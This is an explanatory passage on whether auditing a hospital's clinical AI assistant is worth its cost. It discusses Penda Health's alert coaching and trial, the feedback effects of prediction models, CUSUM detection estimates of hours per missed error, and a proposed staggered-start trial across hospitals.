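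Penda Health's experience is perhaps the closest to a test of monitoring. Clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after Penda coached them and showed them their own rates, but the later randomised trial found no clear improvement in patients' outcomes. The earlier study and the trial both compared care with and without the tool, so neither isolates the effect of monitoring.

Monitoring can also prompt the wrong response. El Arab and colleagues cite research on prediction models whose warnings lead hospital staff to prevent the predicted event. Such a model appears to make more false predictions as it becomes more useful, and retraining it on those results could make it worse.

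Without trials, the case for monitoring rests on documented faults and estimates. If the assistant's error rate doubled once in a year, the hospital's CUSUM chart would detect the change after 1.3 months on average. If the fault would otherwise have lasted six months, detecting it then and repairing it at once would prevent about 2,440 bad answers, of which reviewers would have missed about 980. A year of audits takes about 1,000 hours, or roughly one hour for each error that reviewers would have missed. If users' complaints would have exposed the fault after two months, the figure rises to about seven hours per error. The audits prevent no errors in a year without a fault or in a hospital that ignores the warning.

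A group of hospitals could test whether receiving and acting on audit results reduces the number of serious errors that reach patients' charts. All of them would audit answers from the start, but each would begin to receive and act on the results at a randomly chosen date. Researchers could then compare the number of these errors before and after that date. The trial would need many hospitals because large faults are rare. It would also have to exempt severe cases from the delay, because nobody could justify withholding a warning about those.
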